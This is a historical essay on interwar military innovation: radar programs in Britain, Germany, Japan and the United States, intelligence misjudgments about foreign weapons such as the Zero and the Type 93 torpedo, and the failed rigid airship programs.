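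Rosen's theory best explains the air defense system's organization. When radar arrived, the RAF already had observers, telephone lines and operations rooms that could use it, so the committee did not have to invent a system from nothing. The scientists' work best explains how quickly Britain added radar to that system between 1935 and 1939. Posen is right that danger affected the pace. Alexander finds that work on fighter defense slowed after the peace agreements of 1925 and again before the disarmament conference of 1932, then sped up as Germany rearmed.

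Dowding's career fits neither Posen's theory nor Rosen's neatly. He sat on the Air Council, the RAF's governing body, when he backed radar, so he was hardly an outsider. Yet The Strategy Bridge notes that many officers considered research a dead end, and in 1936 the RAF passed him over for its top post. Rosen would expect a service that had embraced air defense to promote the man most closely associated with it. Instead, the RAF gave him Fighter Command, which still ranked behind the bombers.

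## Radar in Germany, Japan and the United States

In 1939 Britain had the best air defense system in the world but not the best radar. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, ranks the German and American prototypes of that year above almost every British set. Japanese scientists had pioneered an important antenna and a tube for generating very short radio waves. But none of the three countries had anything like Britain's Dowding system when it entered the war.

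Beyerchen (1996), in *From radio to radar*, argues that an invention becomes a successful innovation when laymen can envision its uses. He begins with Christian Hülsmeyer's 1904 ship detector. Shipping companies saw it detect objects about three miles away, but none bought it. Money was tight, wireless telegraphy already let ships communicate, and nobody was sure where the device stood under Marconi's patents. By the late 1930s, officers in all three countries could imagine some use for radar, but fewer saw how much organization it would require.

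### German radar and Chain Home

In 1933 Rudolf Kühnhold, a physicist in the German navy's signals research division, suggested that very short radio waves might locate ships and perhaps aircraft. His first transmitter was too weak, and he asked Telefunken, a large radio company, for help. But Wilhelm Runge, who ran its receiver laboratory, considered the idea utopian and said he was short of staff. GEMA, a small new firm, began doing the navy's research in 1934 and was sending pulses by the next year. Its engineers finished a set in February 1936. When they tested it, they missed a ship because the antenna was misaligned, but they detected an aircraft 17 miles away.

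That set led to Freya, which gave early warning of aircraft. GEMA also developed Seetakt, which could find a large warship 9 to 12 miles away. In April 1936 the navy decided to install it on all cruisers and battleships. Runge pursued his own research, and by 1938 he was working on what became Würzburg, a dish-antenna set for aiming antiaircraft guns.

The German sets used much shorter waves than Chain Home. An antenna of width *D* sends out waves of length λ in a beam with an angular width of roughly

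57 × λ / *D* degrees

so a shorter wave gives a narrower beam from the same antenna. The giant version of Würzburg had a dish 7.5 meters across and a wavelength of about 53 centimeters, which gives a beam about 4 degrees wide. At Chain Home's wavelength of roughly 12 meters, the same beam would require an antenna about 170 meters wide. The British engineers did not attempt this, and their stations flooded a wide area with radio waves instead.

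| Set | Wavelength | Range | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain Home | About 12 meters | About 80 miles | Rough direction and height |
| Freya | 2.4 meters | 60 to 75 miles | Better direction, but no height |
| Giant Würzburg (from 1941) | About 53 centimeters | Up to 43 miles | Precise direction and height; distance to within about 15 meters |

Chain Home could detect aircraft at slightly longer range than Freya, but Freya could search in every direction, including inland. On equipment alone, Germany should have had a warning system at least as good as Britain's.

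### Secrecy and weak demand in Germany

The German navy hid Freya, its aircraft-warning radar, from the other services until July 1938, when it demonstrated the set to Hitler and to Hermann Göring, commander of the air force (the Luftwaffe). Göring was furious. The navy told him that radar was a naval weapon and that the Luftwaffe could invent its own. The Luftwaffe ordered Freyas from GEMA anyway, and the navy tried to obstruct its dealings with the company until the end of the war. In this case, rivalry led one service to withhold equipment that another needed, though rivalry between services may also encourage innovation, as Coté argues.

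The Luftwaffe also had less reason than the RAF to build a large warning system, because Germany's plans were mainly offensive and its leaders expected to fight over other countries. In the fall of 1939 the Luftwaffe was still building a line of eight Freya stations and three naval gunnery radars. It saw them largely as a way to use fewer ground observers, and sent their reports over the observers' existing telephone network, which was too slow. Each air district defended its own targets, and the Luftwaffe had no equivalent of the British filter room to combine reports into a single picture.

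Scientists and operators also had little contact. The Luftwaffe's signals section rarely dealt with civilian researchers, and many German scientists regarded experiments as less prestigious work for military engineers. The navy's *Graf Spee*, the first warship with operational radar, went to sea in August 1939 with a poorly trained operator and no technical manuals or circuit diagrams. When the radar failed that October, the chief radio mate needed a week to repair it.

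In January 1939 Germany officially gave up research on very short waves to concentrate on longer ones. It was short of technicians and had no tube that could produce enough power at the shorter wavelengths, so the decision was reasonable at the time. But German researchers then became complacent, and were badly behind once the Allies had a suitable tube.

### Heligoland Bight and the night fighters

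On the second day of the war, German radar detected British bombers approaching the port of Wilhelmshaven, but German fighters were only taking off as the bombers turned for home. Fifteen weeks later, on December 18, 1939, the British sent 24 bombers to the same area, the Heligoland Bight. Freya radar gave warning, and this time the fighters caught them. Two bombers had turned back early, and only ten of the other 22 got home. This impressive improvement makes "underexploited" too strong a word for Germany's use of radar in daylight. But it was an easy test, because the bombers had no fighter escort, the sky was clear and the Germans had only one raid to follow.

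After such losses, the RAF bombed Germany mostly at night, which made defense much harder. General Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, divided the bombers' approach routes into boxes. In each box, controllers used ground radar to guide a fighter toward a single bomber. The Luftwaffe started using Würzburg for this in early 1941, about when Britain opened its first six ground stations for night interception. Germany was therefore roughly level with Britain in ground radar for night fighting, but about ten months behind in airborne radar. Britain introduced an effective radar for night fighters in April 1941, and Germany's first such sets entered service in February 1942. Some German pilots disliked them because the antennas slowed their planes.

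Kammhuber's boxes worked best when bombers arrived a few at a time. If a controller needed ten minutes for each interception, he could handle six bombers an hour, so at least 54 of 60 bombers crossing his box in that hour would get through. From 1942 the RAF sent its bombers in dense streams to exploit this limit.

With a better network, German controllers could have moved fighters between areas, but they often lacked a reliable shared picture of where aircraft were. They would send fighters toward the expected track of a raid, then send more when ground observers reported engine noise. The two groups of fighters sometimes shot at each other, and German guns fired at both. The Luftwaffe did not put its warning system, guns and fighters under one headquarters until February 1944. "Underexploited" is a fair description of this network, even though Germany used many individual radar sets well.

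### Japanese inventions

In 1926 Hidetsugu Yagi, a professor of electrical engineering, introduced an antenna that uses a row of metal rods to concentrate radio waves in one direction. Britain and the United States adopted it for some of their early radars, and Time's *Science* reported that the US Navy called its early radar antennas "yagis". The Japanese services did not realize how useful the antenna was for radar until 1942, when they captured a British searchlight-control set in Singapore.

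Yagi's student Kinjiro Okabe worked on the magnetron, a tube that uses a magnetic field to generate very short radio waves. In 1926 he developed a version that greatly reduced the wavelength. Yoji Ito, a naval engineer who had studied in Germany, continued this research, and by 1939 his group had a water-cooled magnetron that produced about 500 watts at a wavelength of 10 centimeters. Two physicists at the University of Birmingham built their own high-power magnetron the following year. Britain shared it with the United States in September 1940, and it became the basis of Allied microwave radar, which was small enough to fit in aircraft and escort ships.

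Japan had made a promising start, although it did not have a finished weapon and the British design soon produced much more powerful pulses than Ito's. During a naval review in Tokyo Bay in 1939, a 10-centimeter set detected ships about three miles away. Neither Japanese service pursued such work vigorously.

The Japanese army's first operational radar sent out a continuous wave, so operators could tell that an aircraft had disturbed the signal but could not locate it accurately. In 1941 the army ran a network of 120 of these sets along the Sea of Japan, in case the Soviet Union attacked by air. The army turned to pulses after a mission to Germany brought back reports of how the British used them.

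### The fear of giving away a ship's position

Japanese naval officers worried that a ship using radar would reveal itself to the enemy. Their worry had a basis in physics, because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while the one-way signal that a listening enemy receives weakens only with the square. An enemy with a suitable receiver can therefore detect the radar well before its operator can detect him. By the end of 1943, German night fighters were finding British bombers by homing on the bombers' radar.

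This justified switching radar on selectively, but not failing to develop it. The Japanese navy changed its mind after the Battle of Cape Matapan in March 1941, when British ships used radar to surprise an Italian squadron at night and sank two heavy cruisers and two destroyers. Japanese officers credited the victory entirely to radar because they did not know that British codebreakers had revealed the Italian fleet's plans. In August 1941, four months before it attacked Pearl Harbor, the navy ordered a crash radar program.

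Japan's first shipborne radar sets went onto the battleships *Ise* and *Hyūga* in mid-1942, and no Japanese ship at Midway that June had radar. Lookouts spotted the American dive-bombers only when the planes were almost overhead. The Office of the Secretary of Defense cites the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, who doubt that radar alone would have saved the carriers. Japanese fighters had poor radios and used a single frequency for all air operations, and no ship had a room for combining reports and directing the defense.

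Radar made a clearer difference at the Battle of Cape Esperance, off Guadalcanal, on October 11, 1942. American ships closed to within three miles of a Japanese force that had no radar and surprised it, sinking a cruiser and a destroyer. But two months earlier, near Savo Island, a Japanese squadron using night optics had surprised an Allied force and sunk four cruisers. According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, more than 1,000 Allied personnel died, even though 14 of the 23 Allied warships carried surface-search radar. In 1942 experienced Japanese lookouts could still beat American crews who had not learned to use radar properly. Japan's late start in radar became a greater disadvantage as those crews improved.

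Japan had a small electronics industry and, by one estimate, only 5 to 10 percent of the research staff that the United States needed for a full radar program. Its army and navy wasted much of this talent. They ran separate projects, and manufacturers had to keep a separate team for each service and get permission to share information between the teams. Civilian scientists could not board warships to see how their sets performed. The two services even used different frequencies for the equipment meant to distinguish Japanese planes from enemy ones.

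### American radar and the fight for money

American naval engineers noticed the effect behind radar before anyone in the British, German or Japanese programs did. According to the Naval Research Laboratory, Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young were testing radio equipment near the Potomac River in September 1922 when they found that passing ships disturbed the signal. Navy leaders showed no interest. On June 24, 1930, Lawrence Hyland, an engineer at the laboratory, was testing a direction finder near an airfield and saw his meter's needle jump whenever a plane flew over.

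*New Eye for the Navy* (Allison, 1981) draws on the laboratory's records. Taylor sent an 11-page letter describing the discovery to the Bureau of Engineering, which controlled the navy's radio work. In January 1931 the bureau authorized research but provided no money for new staff, and nobody worked on it full time. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the navy allocated no money for more than eight years. That roughly fits 1922 through 1930, but afterward the laboratory had a little money from its general research budget.

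The Bureau of Engineering's reluctance was partly reasonable. The Depression had cut naval budgets, and until 1934 the engineers used continuous waves, which detected planes nearly 50 miles from the transmitter, but only when the receiver was far away from it. This made the system useless on a ship. An army defending a city could place the two parts miles apart, so the navy told the army about the work in January 1932.

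The laboratory's director, Captain Edgar Oberlin, thought the bureau neglected any research that did not meet an immediate need. In October 1931 the bureau took control of the laboratory without consulting him. The officer behind the move, Stanford Hooper, wanted to leave research to private companies. Oberlin took his objections to the General Board and then to Congress. The board mostly agreed with him, but the Secretary of the Navy did not, and Oberlin lost his post in March 1932. But Congress kept a separate appropriation for the laboratory's research.

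Robert Page, a young physicist at the laboratory, built a pulsed radar set that detected a plane about a mile away in December 1934. The muddled display disappointed him so much that he needed a couple of days to recover. Money then ran so short that he designed his next receiver under the budget for a communications project. In 1935 Taylor and a colleague visited James Scrugham, an influential member of the House subcommittee on naval spending, and Congress gave the laboratory another $100,000.

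Support for radar came from administrators as well as scientists. When the laboratory listed its priorities for the new money, it ranked radio detection ninth. The Bureau of Engineering, which had just gotten a new chief, moved it up to third, a decision that ETHW's *Birth of Radio Location in the United States Navy* calls surprising. Page got a full-time assistant that November.

In early 1939 the navy tested the laboratory's radar on the battleship *New York* and a competing set from the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on the *Texas*. The laboratory's set cost about $25,000 and detected aircraft up to 48 miles away, while RCA's cost $60,000 and worked poorly beyond five miles. In one night exercise, Admiral A. W. Johnson, who had reported on the bombing tests of 1921, watched the *New York*'s screen as a destroyer approached with its lights out. He called the equipment "one of the most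 important military developments since the advent of radio itself." The navy ordered 20 sets based on the laboratory's design, and by December 1941 all its carriers had radar.

### Opana

The US Army also had good equipment. By late 1939 its engineers had detected aircraft more than 130 miles away. But the army's airmen had given little thought to home air defense, and an instructor at their tactical school taught that a determined air attack was almost impossible to stop. *Radar Contact!* (DeGering 2018) describes a 1933 exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky, that offers some evidence against that teaching. Sixty-nine observation posts telephoned reports to a headquarters, which relayed them to the fighters' base. Claire Chennault, a fighter instructor, complained that the reports were inaccurate and covered too small an area, but judged that fighters had intercepted far more bombers than in any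 earlier maneuvers.

On the morning of December 7, 1941, operators at the army's radar station at Opana, on the northern coast of Oahu, detected a large group of planes about 130 miles away, the first Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor. The operators telephoned the information center at Fort Shafter, where two people were on duty. The senior one, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, had worked only one previous shift there. He assumed the planes were American B-17 bombers due in from the mainland and took no action.

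Tyler had little chance of making a better decision. The center had no equipment for telling American planes from Japanese ones, no reports of American aircraft movements and no designated approach lanes. The officers who were supposed to direct fighters and coordinate with other forces were absent. Even if Tyler had called the fighter headquarters, the army's alert status would have prevented planes from taking off quickly. Opana gave roughly 45 minutes' warning, more than twice the 19 minutes that Chain Home typically gave against fast bombers. Allison thinks acting on Opana's warning would have reduced the damage but probably not prevented the disaster.

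The navy did better a few months later. In August 1941 it had authorized a radar plotting room on every carrier, and that fall it opened schools for the officers who would direct fighters, drawing on British practice. In February 1942 radar warned the carrier *Lexington* of Japanese bombers off Rabaul, in the southwestern Pacific, and its fighters intercepted them well before they reached the ships.

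### What the three countries had in common

A shortage of money explains the slow American start before 1935 better than it explains German or Japanese problems. Fear of revealing a ship's position was important only in Japan. Secrecy between services did serious damage in Germany and Japan, but in the United States the navy told the army about its discovery and the failure at Opana still happened. An offensive outlook is a good explanation for Germany and the American bomber enthusiasts. It may also apply to Japan, although the naval historians David Evans and Mark Peattie think this cannot be demonstrated.

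The Office of the Secretary of Defense puts more weight on central direction of research. Japan would certainly have benefited from some, since it had few scientists to spare. But the American navy got a good radar from a small team and paid a rival company to build another in case the first failed. Central control mattered more once operators had to combine reports from many radar sets and send fighters to the right place.

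The explanation that fits all three countries is that those responsible for home air defense had not practiced turning a warning into an interception within minutes. They had less reason to practice than the British, who had feared a bombing campaign against London since 1917. An urgent need for early warning seems to have helped American carrier officers, who had learned from war games that a few bombs could disable a flight deck. They began organizing around radar before the United States entered the war. But need alone was not enough, since Germany was under heavy air attack for years before it unified its defenses.

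## What intelligence services saw of foreign innovation

Armed forces could learn about new weapons by watching their rivals as well as by developing their own. Attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad, did most of this work. They toured bases, read the local press and reported home. The process could fail if observers did not collect the facts, analysts misinterpreted them, or commanders accepted the analysis but did not act on it.

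### Mahnken's study of American intelligence

*Uncovering Ways of War* (Mahnken, 2002) uses formerly classified attaché reports to trace what American intelligence learned about new weapons and methods in Japan, Germany and Britain between 1918 and 1941. *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (Forest, 2003), a review of the book, describes mixed results across its nine cases. The Americans learned some of Germany's best-kept secrets through close relations with German officers, but they understood German air doctrine and missiles poorly, and they did worst in Japan.

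Mahnken found that intelligence services were more inclined to follow established weapons than to search for new ones. They noticed small improvements to weapons proven in war, but struggled with technology and doctrine that nobody had used in combat. They also understood foreign work best when their own armed forces were exploring the same idea, and worst when those forces had ignored or rejected it. These habits are harmful because a service that waits for a weapon to be proven in war leaves little time to prepare for it.

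Reports on German and British tanks helped shape American tank units, and observations of Japanese landings in China influenced the design of American landing craft. A study of real innovations can show what observers missed, but not how often they reported things that did not exist. The American files on Japan contain several such false reports.

### Japanese carriers and the Zero

In the 1920s Japan was fairly easy to observe. *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (Pyke, 2016), a thesis based on the attachés' files, reports that the Japanese Navy Ministry answered American letters about its aircraft and air stations. When the attaché asked about its reserve aviation personnel, the ministry replied that the number was difficult to express in figures, and a Japanese officer later explained that there were none.

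Carriers were harder to observe. Edwards finds that American attachés visited several Japanese battleships but never a carrier. In 1927, when American destroyers approached the carrier *Akagi*, its escorts laid a smokescreen to hide its planes. In 1934 an American destroyer commander steamed through another smokescreen and saw carrier planes landing in poor weather "with apparent ease and safety." In 1940 an American naval aviator watched landings on a Japanese carrier and reported that they were much slower than those on *Saratoga*.

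None of this revealed how Japan would use carriers in battle. The Americans failed to collect that information, but there was little to find, because Japan did not group its carriers into the First Air Fleet until April 1941. American observers assumed that Japanese carrier aviation was poor. William Puleston, a former director of naval intelligence, wrote in 1941 that the two navies had similar ships and tactics but Japan lagged in carriers. This case does not fit Mahnken's pattern well, since the US Navy was also working hard on carriers.

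The Americans often had the facts about Japanese aircraft but misread them. In July 1939 the naval attaché and his two assistants spent an hour inspecting a G3M bomber, an original Japanese design. They admired its construction but called it a copy of a German Heinkel. The next year, an attaché in China sent accurate test results for a captured B5N, then the best carrier attack plane in the world, but nobody pointed out that the Japanese had designed it themselves.

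Japan's new naval fighter, the Zero, entered service in 1940. That November a supposedly reliable source reported that it had two engines, one pulling and one pushing, and the attaché traced this imaginary plane to a Dutch design. In January 1941 the assistant attaché sat in the cockpit of a Zero at an exhibition and recorded its weight and engine power. Some readers of his report thought he had understated the plane's weight and overstated its speed. American engineers could not understand why Japan would build such a light fighter. Japan had trouble making powerful engines, so the designer left out armor and self-sealing fuel tanks to gain range and agility.

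Earlier historians mainly blame racism for these mistakes. Pyke blames Japanese secrecy, which became much tighter after the war in China began in 1937. If prejudice had been the main cause, he argues, the reports of 1922 should have been as bad as those of 1938, but they were far more accurate. Secrecy is a good explanation for the missing facts, but not for why officers who had just inspected the G3M called it a copy. Japan had copied foreign aircraft in the 1920s, and observers kept assuming that it did after it had stopped.

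The mistake about the Zero probably did limited damage. American pilots learned its strengths in their first fights with it, and tests of a captured Zero largely confirmed what they had said. Edwards thinks the early reports had little effect on American war plans because planners already expected capable Japanese pilots and planes. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the dismissive reports Pyke quotes, but the plans were for a long war of attrition and did not depend on the speed of one fighter.

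### The Type 93 torpedo

Japan's Type 93 torpedo burned its fuel with compressed oxygen instead of air. Air is mostly nitrogen, which does not help the fuel burn and leaves a trail of bubbles, so the Type 93 could run farther and left almost no wake. *H-008-3* (Cox, 2017) gives it a range of 22 nautical miles at 35 knots, or 12 at 50 knots. American ships typically fired their torpedoes from within five nautical miles.

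Japan developed its oxygen torpedo partly because of an intelligence mistake. According to NavWeaps, Japan had abandoned work on oxygen torpedoes in 1918 after repeated explosions. In 1926 a Japanese officer visiting Britain overheard that two British battleships would carry them. The British were only adding some oxygen to the air in their torpedoes, but his report restarted the Japanese work, which produced a successful torpedo in 1933.

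In March 1937, American attachés visiting Japan's main torpedo school asked whether the navy was considering torpedoes wider than the usual 21 inches. Their hosts replied that a larger torpedo would be too cumbersome for destroyers, and hurried them over to look at a 21-inch one. In fact, Japanese cruisers had carried 24-inch torpedoes since the early 1920s.

The Americans found a better source in 1940. The Tides of History (2019) describes how Henri Smith-Hutton, the naval attaché in Tokyo, met a man at a tennis club whose school was about to visit a Japanese destroyer. Smith-Hutton taught him how to estimate a torpedo's diameter. After the visit, the man estimated it at up to 25 inches and said that a crewman had boasted of torpedoes that used only oxygen. Smith-Hutton sent this to the Office of Naval Intelligence in Washington on April 22, but it never replied.

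By Cox's account, that office did pass the report to the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's weapons. The bureau rejected it because it believed Japan could not have a better torpedo than the United States and that compressed oxygen was too dangerous. The US Navy had experimented with oxygen torpedoes and given up on them, so this case fits Mahnken's pattern closely. That same month the bureau rejected another accurate report, that Japan had replaced the 6-inch guns on its *Mogami*-class cruisers with 8-inch guns.

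The Bureau of Ordnance had some reason to doubt informants, since others had described planes that did not exist, but it could still have given the report some weight. Suppose its officers had thought there was a one-in-ten chance that Japan had a much better torpedo, and that such a report was four times as likely if the torpedo existed as if it did not. The report would then raise the probability to 31 percent (from odds of 1:9 to 4:9), and a second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to 64 percent (16:9). These numbers are illustrative, but Smith-Hutton's office did have several sources for the larger torpedoes and told Washington that this seemed significant.

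Even a 31 percent chance would have justified warning ships' captains. A torpedo fired from 10 nautical miles at 50 knots takes 12 minutes to arrive. A ship moving at 20 knots travels four nautical miles in that time, so the torpedo will usually miss unless the ship holds a steady course and speed. In several battles around Guadalcanal, American ships did so while firing their guns, because their officers thought they were out of torpedo range.

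American intelligence did not acknowledge Japan's 24-inch torpedo, the Type 93, until April 1943. Cox counts seven American cruisers and nine destroyers among the ships it sank during the war, and more than 3,100 American dead. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Solomons Campaign* (2009) attributes tactical errors through almost the entire campaign to ignorance of the torpedo's range. A warning would have taken almost no effort, though it would not have saved every ship, since the Japanese sometimes achieved complete surprise.

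### When warnings changed American plans

Better information did not always lead to action. American attachés reported in 1934, 1935 and 1937 that Japan was training hard for night attacks, and a reader in Washington heavily underlined the 1937 report. Pyke finds that no American exercise between the wars trained cruisers and destroyers to fight similar ships at night. Cox adds that the Navy had severely cut realistic night training after seven destroyers ran aground in 1923. More reports about Japan would probably not have led the Navy to train more for night fighting, because it expected battleships to decide the war in daylight.

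The Navy responded more readily to a report when it could do so by improving something it already planned to build. In 1936 American radio interception revealed that the modernized Japanese battleship *Nagato* could make 25 knots, rather than the 23.5 the Navy had assumed. The General Board then raised the required speed of its next battleships to 27 knots. The Navy also ordered six large cruisers of the *Alaska* class because of supposedly reliable reports that Japan was building similar ships. Japan was not building any, but it planned six large cruisers of its own after learning of the American ones.

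These cases suggest that better intelligence would have changed American equipment more easily than American doctrine. Pyke also argues that mistakes about Japanese weapons mattered less than the Americans' accurate judgment that Japan lacked the oil and industry for a long war. He thinks perfect knowledge of Japanese weapons and tactics would not have stopped the first attacks, because American forces in the Pacific were weak and Japan surprised them. His argument is convincing for December 1941, but less so for the battles around Guadalcanal, which began eight months later, because by then the Navy had had time to change how its captains maneuvered.

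### The *Graf Zeppelin II* flights

In the spring of 1939 Britain was building 350-foot towers along its coast for Chain Home, its radar network. NSA's *First Airborne Elint Collection* explains that German intelligence mostly took them for communications masts. General Wolfgang Martini, who ran the Luftwaffe's signals service, suspected they were for radar because Germany was developing its own. He persuaded Göring to let him use an airship, which could hover long enough to record signals.

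The airship was the *Graf Zeppelin II*, although the NSA article gives the number of an older airship. It flew toward the Suffolk coast in May with Martini aboard, and his technicians heard only an unidentified crackling. A second flight in early August went as far north as the naval base at Scapa Flow and also failed to identify the radar. British stations tracked the airship both times. According to Bournemouth University's *The prototype CH system*, its echo in August was so large that operators first described it as 50 to 100 aircraft, approaching at only 60 miles an hour.

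Explanations of the German failure differ. Bournemouth University suggests that the Germans mistook Chain Home's widely spread radio waves for interference, perhaps from the electricity grid. Pen and Sword reports that Martini listened on the wrong wavelengths and concluded that the stations were switched off. *Zeppelin Chain Home 1939* (2013) gives the account of Breuning, who blamed Martini. Breuning wrote that the general ignored repeated requests to stop sending strong test signals, which drowned out the 10-to-12-meter band. Chain Home used that band, so the signals would have ruined the search. Breuning had an obvious reason to blame someone else, but his account also explains the crackling.

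The flights did not detect the signal, but this was only weak evidence that Britain had no radar, since the receivers might have missed the signal. Martini remained suspicious, but the result made it harder to interest Göring. In the summer of 1940 Martini set up listening stations on the French coast, which confirmed that the British had radar.

The Luftwaffe did not understand the Dowding system, which the radar served. *Luftwaffe Air Intelligence During the Battle of Britain* attributes this to poor organization, the low standing of intelligence officers and a lack of coordination between agencies. Even a successful flight in 1939 would have revealed only the radar's radio signals. To understand the whole system, Germany would have needed sources inside the RAF or a careful study of how British fighters kept finding German bombers.

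### British and French estimates of German strength

The British had trouble judging the Luftwaffe too. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Air Intelligence* (1997) describes an Air Ministry intelligence branch of just under 40 officers between the wars. From 1935 the branch could work out the organization of German long-range units from their radio traffic patterns. But it had no fully developed technical section, and in 1939 a single squadron leader was responsible for photographic reconnaissance. The branch was therefore better equipped to count German bombers than to judge what they could do.

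*The Ultimate Enemy* (Wark, 2010) argues that faulty intelligence assessments were crucial in shaping appeasement, Britain's policy of making concessions to Germany. Wark divides the assessments into four phases. From 1933 to 1935, German secrecy hindered intelligence collection, and the Air Staff underestimated how quickly Germany would expand. A calmer phase followed in 1935–36. From autumn 1936 to autumn 1938, planners became deeply pessimistic and tended to assume the worst. In the last year before the war, they became more confident, which Wark also considers a misjudgment.

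The pessimism came from misinterpretation as well as missing facts. The Luftwaffe was preparing mainly for campaigns alongside the German army, but British planners feared that Germany would open a war by bombing London, an attack much like the one the RAF's own bombing enthusiasts imagined making on an enemy. In September 1938 General Hellmuth Felmy, who was studying an air war against Britain, reported that the Luftwaffe could not win such a war from bases in Germany.

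French leaders were also impressed. General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, toured German air bases in August 1938 and came home convinced that his force would not last long in a war. By 1940 French estimates of German armor ran as high as 7,000 tanks, nearly three times the number Germany had available in the west. Exaggerated numbers could make waiting behind fortifications seem safer. But French officers knew about the panzer divisions, so ignorance of them does not explain France's failure to adapt. In *Strange Victory* (2000), the historian Ernest May argues that the Allies had enough strength in 1940 but failed to use intelligence to question their assumptions about where Germany would attack.

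In Britain, overestimating the Luftwaffe probably helped air defense, because fear of bombing made it easier to fund radar. But the same fear strengthened the case for building more bombers to deter Germany. It also contributed to the government's 1934 decision to favor the air force at the army's expense, which left Britain less able to support France on land.

It is harder to judge the effect of the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France accepted Germany's demand for part of Czechoslovakia. Fear of air attack encouraged the British to settle, and they used the following year to extend Chain Home and build fighters. Germany also rearmed that year, and acquired Czech tanks when it occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939.

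Radar was cheap enough that Britain could have justified buying it even if planners had estimated a much smaller threat from German bombers. A more accurate estimate in 1938 would have shown that bombers flying from Germany could not defeat Britain, but that conclusion depended on where the bombers were based, and less than two years later the Luftwaffe was flying from France.

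## Interwar technologies that failed

Between the wars, some officers backed weapons that seemed about as promising as tanks, carriers and radar but turned out badly. *Five Costs of Military Innovation*, published in War on the Rocks, notes that every successful innovation has many rivals that never get past an idea or a prototype. Officers in the 1920s had to choose without knowing which innovations would work. Those who doubted tanks, carriers and radar now look like obstacles because all three mattered in the Second World War.

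### Rigid airships

In 1919 the rigid airship, a metal frame with bags of gas inside it, looked at least as good an investment as the aircraft carrier. By the Naval Research Laboratory's figures for 1917, an airship could fly 4,600 miles and lift 68,000 pounds, while a Sopwith Camel fighter could fly 300 miles and lift 500 pounds. The US Navy's General Board had endorsed the development of zeppelins in April 1916, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Airships Dirigibles*. In 1919 Admiral William Sims, who soon afterward brought aircraft into the Newport war games, predicted that every first-rate naval power would have rigid airships in its fleet (reprinted in ZRS the Movie's *The US Navy and the Rigid Airship*). Pennoyer (1922) wrote in *Rigid Airships in the United States Navy* that they would "undoubtedly" join the American fleet in the near future.

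The Navy wanted airships to find the Japanese fleet in the Pacific. It was short of cruisers, the usual scouts, and the London treaty of 1930 limited it to 18 heavy ones. *What About the Airship?* (Miller, 2020) reports a calculation that ten airships carrying 40 planes could do the scouting of 40 cruisers in a third of the time.

In 1934, Lieutenant Commander Herbert Wiley, an airship captain, assumed that a scout could see 40 miles to each side and move at 60 knots. An airship alone would then search a strip 80 miles wide, covering about 58,000 square miles in twelve hours. If it kept one plane 80 miles away on each side, the strip would be 240 miles wide and the area about 173,000 square miles. The planes could also find the enemy while the airship stayed out of sight.

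| Airship | Lost | Deaths | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R38, built in Britain for the US Navy | August 1921 | 44, including 16 Americans | The Navy continued its program |
| *Shenandoah* (US) | September 1925 | 14 | Congress authorized two larger airships |
| R101 (Britain) | October 1930 | 48 | Britain gave up large airships |
| *Akron* (US) | April 1933 | 73 | Congress did not replace it, but *Macon* entered service |
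| *Macon* (US) | February 1935 | 2 | The Navy never built another |

After *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm over Ohio, a congressional committee argued that "money and lives are not wasted if only the work goes on." But continuing could not recover either, and the committee should have asked only what the next airship was likely to achieve. According to the Navy Lakehurst Historical Society, the General Board recommended just one new airship, and only if the money came from outside the Navy's normal budget. Admiral William Moffett, who was also building up carrier aviation, insisted on two and got them. He also had to worry that the Army might take over airships if the Navy gave them up. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists such competition between services as one cause of inflated hopes for new weapons.

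Britain's R101 was a civil airship, meant to link the empire by air. After its builders lengthened it to gain lift, it made only one more trial flight, in calm weather and without a full-speed run. A few long flights in bad weather could have revealed its problems before it carried passengers, but Lord Thomson, the minister responsible, wanted to visit India and return in time for an imperial conference. Days after the trial, R101 left for India with Thomson on board and crashed in France after about eight hours. The crash killed Thomson, the chief supporter of a program that depended heavily on political support. Britain then scrapped the R100, a rival airship that had cost £350,000 and had flown to Canada and back that summer.

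The American airships *Akron* and *Macon* together cost $7,825,000. Each was 785 feet long and could launch and recover small fighters from a trapeze under the hull. *Akron* joined its first fleet exercise in January 1932 without planes. In its second, that June, its captain left its planes ashore. He used the airship itself as the scout, as the Germans had in the First World War, and enemy planes attacked it repeatedly. *Macon* took part in seven exercises in 1933 and 1934, and umpires ruled it destroyed nine times. Admiral David Sellers, who commanded the US Fleet, reported that it had "failed to demonstrate its usefulness."

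Admiral Ernest King, Moffett's successor at the Bureau of Aeronautics, reasonably objected that the exercises took place in small areas full of carrier planes, where an airship's range was useless. Wiley took command of *Macon* in 1934 and trained its planes to scout ahead. King persuaded the Navy to schedule a trial over the open ocean west of Hawaii, but *Macon* crashed before it could take part. The Navy had spent nearly $8 million on two long-range scouts and lost both before giving either a fair test at long range.

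Pressure to prove the airships' worth made accidents more likely. In 1931 Moffett suggested keeping one out for long periods, "even looking for bad weather." *Akron* flew into a violent storm off New Jersey on April 4, 1933, and Moffett was among the dead. A court of inquiry partly blamed the captain's judgment. In September 1934 the bureau sent parts to strengthen *Macon*'s tail but said the work was not urgent. Wiley put off some of the work to keep flying, and the tail failed where it had not been reinforced. Only two men died when *Macon* went down, partly because it carried life jackets and rafts, which *Akron* had mostly lacked. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday Gasbags and Hookers* (2009), one of the two jumped from too high and the other swam back for his belongings.

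The least deadly crash in the table ended the American program because the Navy had lost most of its reasons for having airships. The Army now wanted long-range bombers, so the Navy no longer needed airships to keep the Army out. The Navy was developing the PBY Catalina, a flying boat that could do much of the same scouting, and the treaty limits on cruisers were about to lapse. President Franklin Roosevelt said he would rather spend the money on patrol planes. When the Navy asked for a new training airship, he insisted on one too small to carry aircraft, then canceled it in 1939.

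A sensible test would have compared how well an airship with planes, cruisers, and flying boats could search the open ocean. The U.S. Naval Institute says the trapeze was developed on the older airship *Los Angeles*, which the Navy had permission to use in military exercises from 1931. The Navy could have run the test then, while *Macon* was still under construction. The airship might well have proved the better scout.

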